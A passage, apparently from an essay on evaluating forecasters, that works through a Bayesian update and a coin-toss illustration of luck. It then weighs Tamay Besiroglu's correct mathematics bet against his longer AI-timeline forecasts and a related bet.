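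$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.7^8 \times 0.3^2} \approx 1.3$$

Someone who started out 50% confident in the ease-of-checking explanation should move to about 56%. A single result that was 80% likely under that explanation and 20% likely under its rival would have moved them to 80%.

Luck can also produce a good score. If 100 people each made ten forecasts by tossing a coin, about five of them would get at least eight right, and those five would probably be the ones we heard from afterwards.

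Besiroglu was right about mathematics, by a wide margin, when a leading mathematician was wrong. But in 2025 he and Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that human-level AI would take about three more decades. He and Matthew Barnett had earlier offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur before 2026. By February 2025, their chance of winning was 8% on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Anyone who treats the *Annals* bet as proof of his general outlook would also have to accept the three-decade forecast.
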